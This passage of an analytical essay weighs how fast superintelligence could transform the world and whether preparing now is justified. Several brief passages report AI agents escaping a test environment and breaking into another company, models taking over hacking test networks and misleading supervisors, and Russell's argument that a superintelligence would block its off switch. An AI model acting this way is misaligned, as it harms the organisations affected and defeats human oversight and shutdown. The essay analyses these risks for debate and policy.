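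An overall growth rate can also rise without any company growing faster than before. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with the revenue of AI companies, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic 10-fold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the overall rate rose towards Anthropic's. A measure of AI progress could speed up in the same way if a company that had always improved faster took the lead, so it is better to track each company separately.

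A speed-up could grow for several years without a loop, because Anthropic's staff could keep getting faster just by handing more of their work to AI. Once AI does nearly all of that work, further growth in the speed-up has to come from better AI or more computing power. The clearest sign of a loop would be a speed-up that kept growing after that point while compute grew no faster than before. Shrinking generation times would be further evidence.

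For now, the most useful measure to watch is probably the length of task that AI can complete without help. At OpenAI it was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the results for July alone were similar.

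## Whether the effects would be massive and fast

At the start of his 2014 book, Bostrom compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are far stronger than we are, but our brains are better, and their survival now depends more on us than on them. He argues that our future would depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed us. The comparison supports the impact premise, the claim that a superintelligence would have massive effects on the world.

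One objection is that human power came from culture and numbers as much as from brains. People with brains about as good as ours have existed for some 300,000 years, and for nearly all of that time they lived in small bands and posed little threat to gorillas. When farming began, around 12,000 years ago, the world had perhaps a few million people. Today it has over eight billion, who share knowledge accumulated over thousands of years. Brains barely changed in those 12,000 years, so something else must explain most of the increase in power.

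This is a good objection to crediting brains alone, but it doesn't weaken the impact premise much. Gorillas had just as much time and never accumulated knowledge on anything like the human scale, so a better brain seems necessary. A machine also wouldn't have to wait 12,000 years for a culture or a population, since it could learn from human writing and its owners could copy it.

### A century in a decade

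*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) bases its case mainly on how many AI researchers there could be. At the time, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the compute available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If those trends held, a company that could run 1,000 AI researchers one year could run 25,000 equally good ones the next. By comparison, the total effort of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year.

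While AI does little of the world's research, even 25-fold annual growth in its research effort barely raises the total. But suppose AI and people each contribute one unit of effort. A year later, people contribute 1.04 units and AI contributes 25, so the total has risen from 2 to about 26.

Developers could also use the gains to make each AI researcher faster or more capable, which might help more than adding copies. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands. The team voted on each move, with suggestions from four world-class players.

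To estimate how much progress this effort would bring, they use the same kind of growth equation as Jones. Here A is the technology of the whole economy, S is research effort and α is a constant:

(dA/dt)/A = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

The exponents again allow for duplicated work (0.75) and for ideas getting harder to find (−2.4). If research effort grows 4 percent a year, technology improves by a steady 1.25 percent a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). After a century at that rate, the same workers and equipment produce about 3.5 times as much.

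To fit that century into a decade, technology has to improve ten times as fast. Research effort must first jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 is about 10. It must then grow by 40 percent a year instead of 4, because people and machines would use up the easy ideas ten times as fast. Ten years of that growth multiplies research effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold (21.5 × 29).

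MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this requirement with two scenarios for the decade after AI matches the total research effort of humans.

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
| Compute for running models | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

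The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages have stopped training runs from growing and that AI does not set off a self-sustaining loop of software improvements. Even so, research effort rises about 16,000 times more than it would need to for a century of progress in a decade. In the model, that produces more than 300 years of progress.

The numbers are this large partly because the model counts thinking as the only input to research. Real research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments to finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse adjust for this by giving thinking a weight of 70 percent and physical inputs 30 percent, roughly the shares of research spending that go to wages and to everything else. If physical inputs don't grow at all, thinking has to increase about 10,000-fold instead of 620-fold, which is still far less than ten million.

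They add that if laboratory time were scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the most useful experiments. Simulations could replace some experiments. DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to match one year of its output. But finding a protein's structure is only an early step in developing a medicine.

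The 70–30 adjustment still assumes that more thinking always speeds up research to a useful degree. In a footnote that credits Trammell, they try a more pessimistic assumption, in which extra researchers eventually have little to do except wait for experiments. Ten million times the effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear". So the conclusion can hold despite large errors in the growth rates, but it depends heavily on how well thinking can replace physical work.

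AI researchers were split on a similar claim even before the recent acceleration. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked them about the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The typical respondent put the chance that this was broadly correct at between 41 and 60 percent, about the same as in 2016.

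### From better ideas to more factories

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a burst of new technology to lead to a burst of industrial growth. Until now, machines have needed people to run them, so a company that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of workers. If AI and robots could do nearly all physical work, factories could make the parts for more factories, and industry could keep doubling without more people.

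How fast the number of automated factories doubled would depend on how long they took to build. A new high-tech factory usually takes one to three years, though Tesla's plant in Shanghai took ten months. Suppose automated factories working at full capacity could build an equal number of new ones in two years, and their owners used three-quarters of that capacity to do so. The number of factories would then grow by 75% every two years, doubling about every two and a half years.

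The economics of robots suggest that growth could be faster. A robot that costs $100,000 and works almost round the clock could put in about five times the hours of an employee who earns $50,000 a year, so its work would be worth about $250,000 a year. After $25,000 a year for electricity and upkeep, it would pay for itself in under six months. An owner who reinvested everything could double the number of robots every six months.

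That calculation assumes a robot that can do everything the employee does. MacAskill and Moorhouse say the general-purpose robots of 2025 are about as dexterous as an extremely drunk person. The calculation also keeps wages at $50,000, although adding many robots would make each robot's work less valuable. People would have to help build the first good robots, so even MacAskill and Moorhouse expect industrial growth to start fairly gradually.

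They see plenty of room for growth to continue. People use energy equal to only about 0.01 percent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Solar panels on less than 2 percent of the oceans could supply a hundred times as much, though they would need more copper than all known deposits contain. A hundredfold increase would take between six and seven doublings, or about 16 years at one doubling every two and a half years. Physics seems to allow much faster growth than that, since fruit flies can double their total mass in under a week, but construction can also be slowed by requirements such as planning permission.

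### Whether intelligence brings power

The programmer Maciej Ceglowski thinks people who worry about superintelligence overrate what intelligence can do. In Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk about Bostrom's book, he imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking was almost completely paralysed, so, like an AI on a server, he would have to get his way by talking. He could work out how cats behave, but he couldn't talk an unwilling cat into the carrier. Ceglowski thinks even Einstein, who could grab his cat, might have struggled. He also describes how Australian soldiers with machine guns failed to cull emus in the 1930s because the birds scattered.

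The cats and emus show that the cleverer side can lose a particular contest. But most cats do get taken to the vet, and people decide what cats eat and whether they have kittens. After the soldiers gave up on the emus, Western Australia paid hunters a bounty for each bird, and they claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934. The state won by finding a better method, and we would expect intelligence to help with that. Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat, and an AI with money and an internet connection could also hire people.

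Ceglowski's desert island example is harder to answer. If a shipwreck stranded Intel's best chip designers on an island, he says, they would need centuries to start making microchips again, because their abilities depend on tools, suppliers and other people's knowledge. A superintelligence on an isolated computer would have the same problem. But AI companies connect their models to the internet and sell access to businesses, so a superintelligence would probably have access to much of civilisation from the start. How much it could do would depend on that access as well as on its intelligence.

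Some things would be beyond any intelligence, such as precisely forecasting the weather for a day next year. Weather is a chaotic system, so tiny errors in measurement grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend useful forecasts by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes this point about the weather in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk he gave to AI researchers in July. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are similar and that people are already close to the limit on them. He and Sayash Kapoor have proposed two examples, forecasting events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they repeat their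 prediction that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at either.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied that humans evolved on the savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasting, so it would be strange if they had reached the maximum. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their claim is about what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI, and not about biology. They argue that a team of expert forecasters with simple software can predict nearly as well as the available data allow, and that better AI would help the team as well.

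Even if they are right about elections, a superintelligence wouldn't need to predict everything to have massive effects. People can build houses that stay warm through next winter's storms without being able to forecast those storms. The impact premise would be much weaker if science and engineering were close to their limits, but the progress of the past century gives little sign that they are.

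### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" technologies. They expect AI to transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, so they disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse more about how soon the effects will come than about how large they will be.

They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers improve a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use them, and whole organisations change to take advantage of them. Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and says it has hardly begun, even in programming.

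His example is the electrification of factories, which once had a single large steam engine that drove every machine through belts and gears. At first, owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric one, and they gained little. They benefited much more once they put power wherever they needed it and rearranged the building around an assembly line, a change that took 40 years and also required them to hire and train workers differently.

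Unreliability also slows adoption. An AI agent with a 70 percent success rate may succeed at the same tasks every time, or it may fail unpredictably at any of them. A business can safely hand over work only in the first case. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy had risen sharply.

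This is good evidence about the AI of 2026, but parts of it apply less well to superintelligence. A system that often failed at ordinary work wouldn't count as superintelligent, so unreliability should be much less of an obstacle by then. Reorganising companies and changing laws would still take time, though the comparison with electricity is imperfect even there. People had to work out how to redesign factories and retrain workers to use electric motors, whereas a superintelligence could do most of that planning itself, if its owners let it.

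Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI. Narayanan says that a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would already be a catastrophe for democracy and human dignity, even if the systems had good aims. Their slow timetable is therefore partly a recommendation. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would follow it, because a country that waived permit requirements and let automated industry grow as fast as possible could soon have most of the world's industry.

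Narayanan's position on recursive self-improvement has shifted a little. In the 2025 guide, he and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. In the July 2026 talk, he said people should take it seriously, and that his framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity" of that kind. But he still denies that anything a company achieves in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

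### Speed inside and outside the laboratory

An AI company could reach superintelligence within months while life outside the company changed little. The speed premise is about change in the outside world, so evidence that models are improving quickly supports it only indirectly. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same distinction, and its author suspects that better AI will do less to remove barriers outside AI companies than people often assume.

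AI capabilities are already growing faster than their use. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR's measure of the length of software task that models can complete about half the time. It rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase. ChatGPT's weekly users grew only fourfold, from about 200 million to 800 million, between mid-2024 and late 2025. That is still extremely fast for any product, but many of those people weren't using the best models. Narayanan and Kapoor report that hardly anyone used ChatGPT's reasoning models for nearly a year, until OpenAI began switching users to them automatically.

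In August 2026, the Axios article *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that we are now in the singularity. The article cautioned that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies would have to redesign how they work and governments would have to develop expertise. The Government Office for Science describes five possible futures for 2030, including one called "Take-Off" in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It expects barriers to adoption in all five, but also expects commercial and military pressure to drive rapid adoption in most.

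In drug development, slow trials limit the gain from faster thinking. Suppose a new drug takes 5 years to find and design, then 7 years of trials that nobody can shorten. If a superintelligence could find and design the drug instantly, the total would fall from 12 years to 7, making the process only about 1.7 times as fast.

But the 7-year wait doesn't limit how many drugs arrive at the end of it. If the superintelligence designed a thousand promising drugs in the first week, and hospitals could find enough volunteers to test them all together, the results would all come in at about the same time. The effect on medicine would look small for 7 years, and then it might be enormous. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that fixed lags of a few years would delay the century of progress in technology generally, but wouldn't cancel it.

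Some of the 7 years might also be avoidable. Narayanan says that trials often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of people, yet the first Covid-19 vaccines went from design to approval in under a year. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, companies ran stages of testing at the same time, and the disease was so common that differences between the vaccinated and control groups soon appeared. None of that would help much with a drug meant to prevent dementia 20 years later, because researchers would still have to wait to see who developed it.

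In purely digital fields, the steps after discovery can be very short. Machines checked the Riemann proof within a day, and a company can send new software to a billion phones in about the same time. Nobody has to build or test anything physical, so more of the speed gained in research can carry over to the outside world.

The speed premise also depends on how quickly society can prepare, and preparation may be slow for the same reasons that adoption is slow. A government that takes ten years to start using AI in its own offices may take just as long to write good rules for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the danger by imagining the past century at ten times its actual speed. In their version, the first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of fission, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real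 negotiations, believed that the Americans would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

### Hacking and shipping

Two sets of results on digital work from 2026 seem to support opposite conclusions. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the small, weakly defended practice network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking. By December, both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the institute's hardest network without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so.

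The hardest network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. But nobody was defending it during the tests, OpenAI's safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A real company might have noticed the intruder and cut it off. The results are therefore strong evidence that the models' ability rose very fast, but weaker evidence about how much damage they would do outside the laboratory.

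In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how using AI affects programmers' actual work. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

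| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers produced 17 times as much code but released only 30 percent more software. People still have to review the changes and decide what to ship, and AI had sped up those steps much less. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app stores. More new apps appeared, but their total use in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any store. The extra apps may be poor, people may not have found them yet, or people may not want to spend more time on apps.

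They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which makes the two very poor substitutes. If thinking and laboratory work were equally poor substitutes, a century of progress in a decade would be impossible without a large increase in laboratory work. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's weights of 70 percent for thinking and 30 percent for physical inputs, even unlimited thinking would raise research effort by only about 49 percent if physical inputs stayed fixed. Nobody knows whether the software figure applies to laboratories, and it describes a period when people did most of the reviewing. A superintelligence could review its own code, but it would still need laboratory work to grow a cell culture.

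The study leaves out software that companies write only for themselves, and it measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads. It appeared in May, before the models that took over the institute's hardest network.

The hacking and programming results are compatible, because a new app needs reviewers to approve it and customers to want it, while an attack can succeed without anyone adopting anything. We should therefore expect AI to change computer crime and espionage faster than it changes the software industry, even if the same models do both. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan answer a critic with a similar view. He accepts that AI's effects on the economy so far look like those of a normal technology, but he expects it to become dangerous quickly in many fields and thinks this justifies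 restricting what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, but they admit that governments have been reluctant to invest in that.

### Effects that need physical change

Whether a massive effect could also be a fast one depends largely on how much of the physical world has to change first.

| Effect | Physical change needed | What would set the pace |
|---|---|---|
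| Taking over computer networks | None | How quickly defenders find and fix weaknesses |
| New mathematics, designs and software | None | Checking the work and getting people to use it |
| Automating office work | Mostly more computers | Law, trust and the reorganisation of companies |
| New medicines | Some | Trials in people |
| Far more energy, housing or machinery | A great deal | Construction, and how fast robots can build robots |

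The first two effects could begin within days of a superintelligence's arrival. The last would probably take years, even on MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures. If industry doubled every two and a half years, its growth would be astonishing by historical standards, but people would have time to notice it. The timing of office automation is the hardest to estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse's account suggests it could happen quickly because it needs little construction, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to take decades to reorganise. New companies that used AI from the start might avoid much of that delay, because they would have no old structure to change.

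A superintelligence could also cause physical effects without building anything, because software already controls power grids, factories and payment systems. Switching off a city's electricity takes far less time than building a power station. Most of the benefits people hope for, such as cures and cheap energy, need trials or construction, but some of the worst disruptions don't. Harmful effects could therefore arrive years before helpful ones, even if far more people were working on the helpful ones.

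## Whether the possibility is a reason to act now

People can think superintelligence deserves attention without thinking it is likely. RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed Jim Mitre, one of its vice presidents, for *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025). He and a colleague had written a paper on the security problems that machines of human or superhuman intelligence would create, without trying to guess whether such machines would arrive in a few years, a few decades or never. Mitre calls their arrival plausible, and thinks the consequences would be so great that the US government should prepare now.

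Mitre argues that a large enough effect is worth preparing for even if its probability is modest. There are two other arguments for starting that preparation now. It may take longer than any warning would allow, and people might be unable to undo some mistakes made with a superintelligence.

### High stakes at a modest probability

Let p be the chance that superintelligence arrives, and q the amount by which preparing would lower the chance of a disaster if superintelligence arrives. Let L be the loss from the disaster and C the cost of preparing. On a simple expected-value calculation, preparing is worthwhile if p × q × L is greater than C.

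Suppose p is 5 percent, preparation would make a disaster one percentage point less likely, and the disaster would cost as much as the world produces in a year, roughly $120 trillion. Preparation is then worth up to $60 billion. If p were one in a million, it would be worth only $1.2 million. The same calculation works for benefits people would miss by being unprepared, so it doesn't assume a superintelligence would be hostile.

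Some critics think this reasoning is a case of Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a reward. You put the chance that he can deliver at one in a quadrillion, so he promises a reward worth ten quadrillion wallets. Multiplying the chance by the reward gives ten wallets, so you should apparently hand yours over. Most people conclude that we shouldn't act on tiny chances of vast rewards.

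The objection would be good if the probabilities were tiny, but few people who have studied the question think they are. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within the decade at 10 percent, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, an article hostile to the warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put it above 10 percent. Two people who chose to work on AI's dangers aren't a fair sample. But in the large 2023 survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and an even chance by 2047.

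Sceptics who reject all these figures may still find it hard to reach a tiny probability. To get one in a million, they would have to give equivalence, extension and amplification only a 1 percent chance each, assuming the steps before it held. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence lowers the probability, but the probability would have to be far lower before cheap preparation stopped being worthwhile.

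The objection has more force against q. One person who donates $100 to AI research has a tiny chance of changing the outcome, and may be close to the position of the man with the wallet. A government deciding whether to fund a whole field of research isn't in that position, unless nothing anyone does now could help. Some advocates also make L astronomically large by counting everyone who might ever live, but the example of one year's output shows that the argument doesn't need to count them.

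### Whether preparation can wait

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that the right time to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take. A distant problem can therefore be urgent if solving it will take a long time.

Suppose preparation takes 10 years and clear signs of superintelligence appear 3 years before it arrives. People who wait for the signs will always finish 7 years late, while those who start now will finish late only if superintelligence arrives within 10 years.

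| Superintelligence arrives in | Shortfall if people wait for signs | Shortfall if people start now |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 7 years | 5 years |
| 8 years | 7 years | 2 years |
| 10 years | 7 years | none |
| 20 years | 7 years | none |
| 50 years | 7 years | none |

The bottom row is the weakest case for starting now, because anyone who knew that superintelligence was 50 years away could wait 40 years and still finish preparing in time. Starting now makes sense because nobody knows the date. If superintelligence were less than 3 years away, the signs would already be visible and the two policies would be the same. Some people think this is the situation in December 2026, after the Riemann proof and METR's report on Anthropic.

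Waiting is the better policy if the warning lasts longer than the preparation takes. With 12 years of warning, people who waited would still finish preparing on time, and they would save their money if superintelligence never came. In 2017, Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, argued that there would be "time enough" to see a superintelligence coming because AI, like most technologies, progresses in small steps. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, replied that AI differs from most technologies, such as cars, because AI systems might build better versions of themselves.

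Small steps give a long warning only if they come slowly, and Shermer didn't show that they would. Torres's reply depends on the amplification premise and on quick rounds of self-improvement. If each round took several years, people might have plenty of time to react. Yudkowsky argues that there will be no fire alarm, and Chan and colleagues worry that automated research could squeeze years of progress into months. Both are reasons to expect a short warning, but neither shows that it will be as short as 3 years.

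Torres has a better answer to another of Shermer's points, that a machine without feelings wouldn't want to do anything. A machine can do damage without wanting to, as a bulldozer can when its throttle is stuck open. Torres also concedes that nobody knows how likely an intelligence explosion is, and that superintelligence may turn out to be "an over-hyped risk". The case for caution then rests on the stakes, and to dismiss it Shermer would need much more confidence than he can justify.

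AI might also speed up the preparation. If AI tools made the work four times as fast once the signs appeared, people could do 12 years' work in a 3-year warning period, more than the 10 years' work needed. But the same tools would probably also speed up the building of a superintelligence, which could shorten the warning to one year. People would then finish only 4 of the 10 years' work.

Finally, people might be able to slow AI down when the signs appeared. A 7-year pause would turn a 3-year warning into a 10-year one, and people would have to prepare early only for the pause itself. That preparation would include a way for companies and countries to check that their rivals had stopped.

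### Whether early work would be useless

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell considers this a false analogy because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments are spending huge sums on making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI instead to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone will breathe. Hubinger lends this comparison some support, since Malone News reports that he acknowledged Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence, that is, for making sure it does what people intend.

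But Russell's comparison doesn't address the best version of Ng's point. Even if thousands of people were about to leave for Mars, nobody could write sensible housing rules for a city there before it was designed. Similarly, research on controlling superintelligence might be wasted if researchers assumed the wrong kind of machine.

The lead-time example shows how much of the early work has to be useful for people to finish in time. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 20 years, with signs after 17, and let f be the share of the work done before the signs that turns out to be useful. People who start now will have done 17f + 3 years of useful work by the time superintelligence arrives. They need 10, so f has to be at least about 41 percent. If f is 20 percent, they finish 3.6 years short, which is still better than the 7 years short they would be if they waited for the signs. If f is zero,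 their 17 years of early work are wasted. Early work could even do harm, for instance by teaching developers how to build more powerful systems.

The history of AI safety research suggests that f is somewhere in between. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and others mostly pictured machines with precisely defined goals, quite unlike today's language models. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, the essayist James O'Sullivan compares that work to medieval theology, brilliant but cut off from how people built AI. He acknowledges, though, that it clarified questions of control and long-term risk that later informed more practical research.

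Early work can also be useful even if superintelligence is never built. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of Bostrom's book, argued that the book's ideas would help people design less powerful systems well. This argument is stronger now than in 2015, because researchers can test the ideas on models that already hack into companies and mislead their supervisors. Ng's complaint was reasonable for much of the research at the time, but it doesn't apply to research on existing systems.

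### Aliens and asteroids

In another of Russell's comparisons, astronomers find a large asteroid that will hit Earth in 2069. He says nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a solution, since we couldn't say in advance how long one would take.

The comparison supports his point about lead times, but it makes superintelligence look simpler than it is. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, while nobody can calculate when superintelligence will arrive, or be sure that it will. Unlike an asteroid, superintelligence could also bring benefits, and people could decide not to build it.

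The asteroid 2024 YR4 is a better comparison. In February 2025, astronomers briefly put its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 at about 3 percent. They observed it more closely rather than dismissing the risk or launching a spacecraft, and within about a week the chance had fallen almost to zero. Gathering information first is often the sensible response to a serious but uncertain threat. But no similar observation can settle whether or when people will build a superintelligence.

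The other comparison comes from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as *Time* retells it. A superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years. It gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office and will respond when it returns.

The joke works because we would be foolish to ignore such a message. But the aliens know their own travel plans, while people who predict superintelligence have often been wrong about dates. The aliens also already exist and have their own aims, so the story makes it easy to think of a superintelligence as a visitor, when people would have designed it. The email might be less worrying if it came from a forecaster who had already named several earlier dates.

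### Mistakes that nobody can undo

People usually make technology safe by trial and error. Engineers studied early aeroplane crashes and built better aeroplanes. With a superintelligence, the first serious error might leave people unable to make corrections.

People could lose the ability to shut down a superintelligence in several ways. If a company published a superintelligent model, anyone could copy it, and nobody could recall all the copies. People might also come to depend on a system so heavily that switching it off would itself be a disaster. Russell argues that a superintelligence with an objective would expect people to try the off switch and would take steps to prevent it, since it couldn't achieve the objective once it was off. Only Russell's argument depends on how the system pursues its aims.

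An example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that building a superintelligence today would bring a gain of 100, and a 10 percent chance that it would bring a loss of 500. The expected value is 90 − 50, or 40, so building it looks worthwhile. Now suppose that 5 years of research would reveal which outcome to expect, and that the delay would reduce the gain from 100 to 90. The expected value of waiting is then 0.9 × 90, or 81, because people would build the system only if they found it was safe.

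If people could undo the mistake with a loss of only 20, building at once would be worth 90 − 2, or 88, which is more than waiting would be worth. So irreversibility can determine which choice is better even when the odds stay the same. But the result also depends on learning something during the delay. If 5 years of research revealed nothing, people would face the same gamble with a smaller gain, and the gamble would be worth only 31. The example also assumes that nobody else builds the system in the meantime.

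Cibralic (2026) goes further in *The Strategist's Dilemma*, arguing that the risk of an irreversible catastrophe should limit which strategies a government may choose, and that leaders may favour their own citizens only within that limit. In the example, raising the gain from 100 to 1,000 would make building at once worth 850, but on Cibralic's approach a larger gain wouldn't automatically justify the risk.

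Delay can cause irreversible harm too. If a superintelligence could cure a disease, some people it could have saved would die during a 5-year wait. Governments can also lock themselves into a bad policy by acting early. In RAND's *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), a video about how the United States should prepare for superintelligence, Matt Chessen argues that committing too early or too late closes off options. The need for caution therefore applies to any choice that is hard to reverse, which would include a permanent ban.

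### Distraction and self-interest

O'Sullivan's essay, published in the magazine *Noema* in December 2025, is mainly about who benefits from talk of superintelligence. He argues that such talk draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm monitors. As evidence, he points to US, British and European policies that focus heavily on future systems. President Biden's executive order on AI, for instance, mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest obligations on developers of very large models.

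These examples show what governments chose to regulate, but not what they would have done if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. They might have passed stronger protections for workers or done nothing. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the distraction claim in survey experiments with about 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophic AI made readers more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with. But officials and researchers have limited time and money, so O'Sullivan could still be right about them.

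Some measures also address both present and future harms. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Rules about testing and reporting incidents would help with break-ins like that one and help governments notice more dangerous systems. These rules would do little for the warehouse worker, who needs labour law instead.

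O'Sullivan also charges that the companies profit from their own warnings. If a company says it is building humanity's last invention, investors may overlook its losses, and governments may treat it as indispensable. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its smaller competitors. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Yann LeCun has called it "intellectually dishonest" for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to warn of the dangers while building the same kind of system.

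Malone News compares the AI companies to the big Chicago meatpackers, which had supported federal meat inspection since 1891. Inspection helped them sell to Europe, and their smaller competitors were less able to afford compliance. The comparison is a good warning that companies can shape rules to suit themselves, but inspection could still be a response to dirty meat while also helping the big packers.

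Reed Albergotti, a reporter who knows the companies well, judges in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Even if they were, readers would have reason to distrust their word but not the argument, which Good published decades before any of these companies existed. Motives matter most where outsiders can't check the evidence. Anthropic chose what to remove from METR's report on its progress, so readers have good reason to ask what it stood to gain.

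### What taking it seriously could mean

People who agree that superintelligence deserves attention now disagree about almost everything else. The main responses depend on different assumptions.

| Response | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Research | The chance isn't negligible, and some early work will stay useful |
| Keeping options open | Nobody yet knows the best policy, and the options are worth what they cost |
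| Managed pacing | Progress may outrun preparation, and rivals can check that everyone has slowed |
| Prohibition until it is safe | The danger outweighs the benefits lost by waiting, and governments can enforce a ban |
| No new rules | Companies have enough reason to be careful, or rules would do more harm than good |

Research is the easiest response to justify, because it costs little and leaves other options open. Brundage thought it worthwhile in 2015 even if highly intelligent machines were decades away. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for it. Superintelligence, if built, might cause a disaster costing a year of the world's output. If Musk's money made that disaster a thousandth of a percentage point less likely, the gift would be justified by about a 1 percent chance that superintelligence will be built.

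Brundage also quoted several doubters, including Yoshua Bengio, who thought AI research might hit a wall of complexity that limits human intelligence too. Bengio added that nobody knew enough to do more than guess. Ten years later he signed a call to prohibit superintelligence and said AI might surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within a few years. His earlier doubts were compatible with funding research but would have been a poor basis for a ban.

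RAND recommends keeping options open. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, summarises its September 2026 paper, which compares seven strategies for the United States, from racing to dominate AI to a worldwide moratorium. The choice between them turns on five unknowns:

- how close AI is to becoming too dangerous to be worth its benefits
- whether people and advanced AI could coexist stably
- whether countries could cooperate to hold AI back
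- whether one country could gain a decisive lead
- whether governments could suppress a rival's AI programme

Since nobody can answer these questions yet, RAND suggests spending money now on things that several strategies would need, including better information about what AI companies and other countries are building, technology for checking that countries are keeping an agreement, and emergency plans. Clark, who has an interest in AI development as a co-founder of Anthropic, likens current US policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

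Some options conflict, however. Mitre warns that a crash programme to build advanced AI first might push China to race too, which would make later cooperation harder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the United States resilient enough that coming second wouldn't be a disaster. That would weaken the reason to race without slowing American research.

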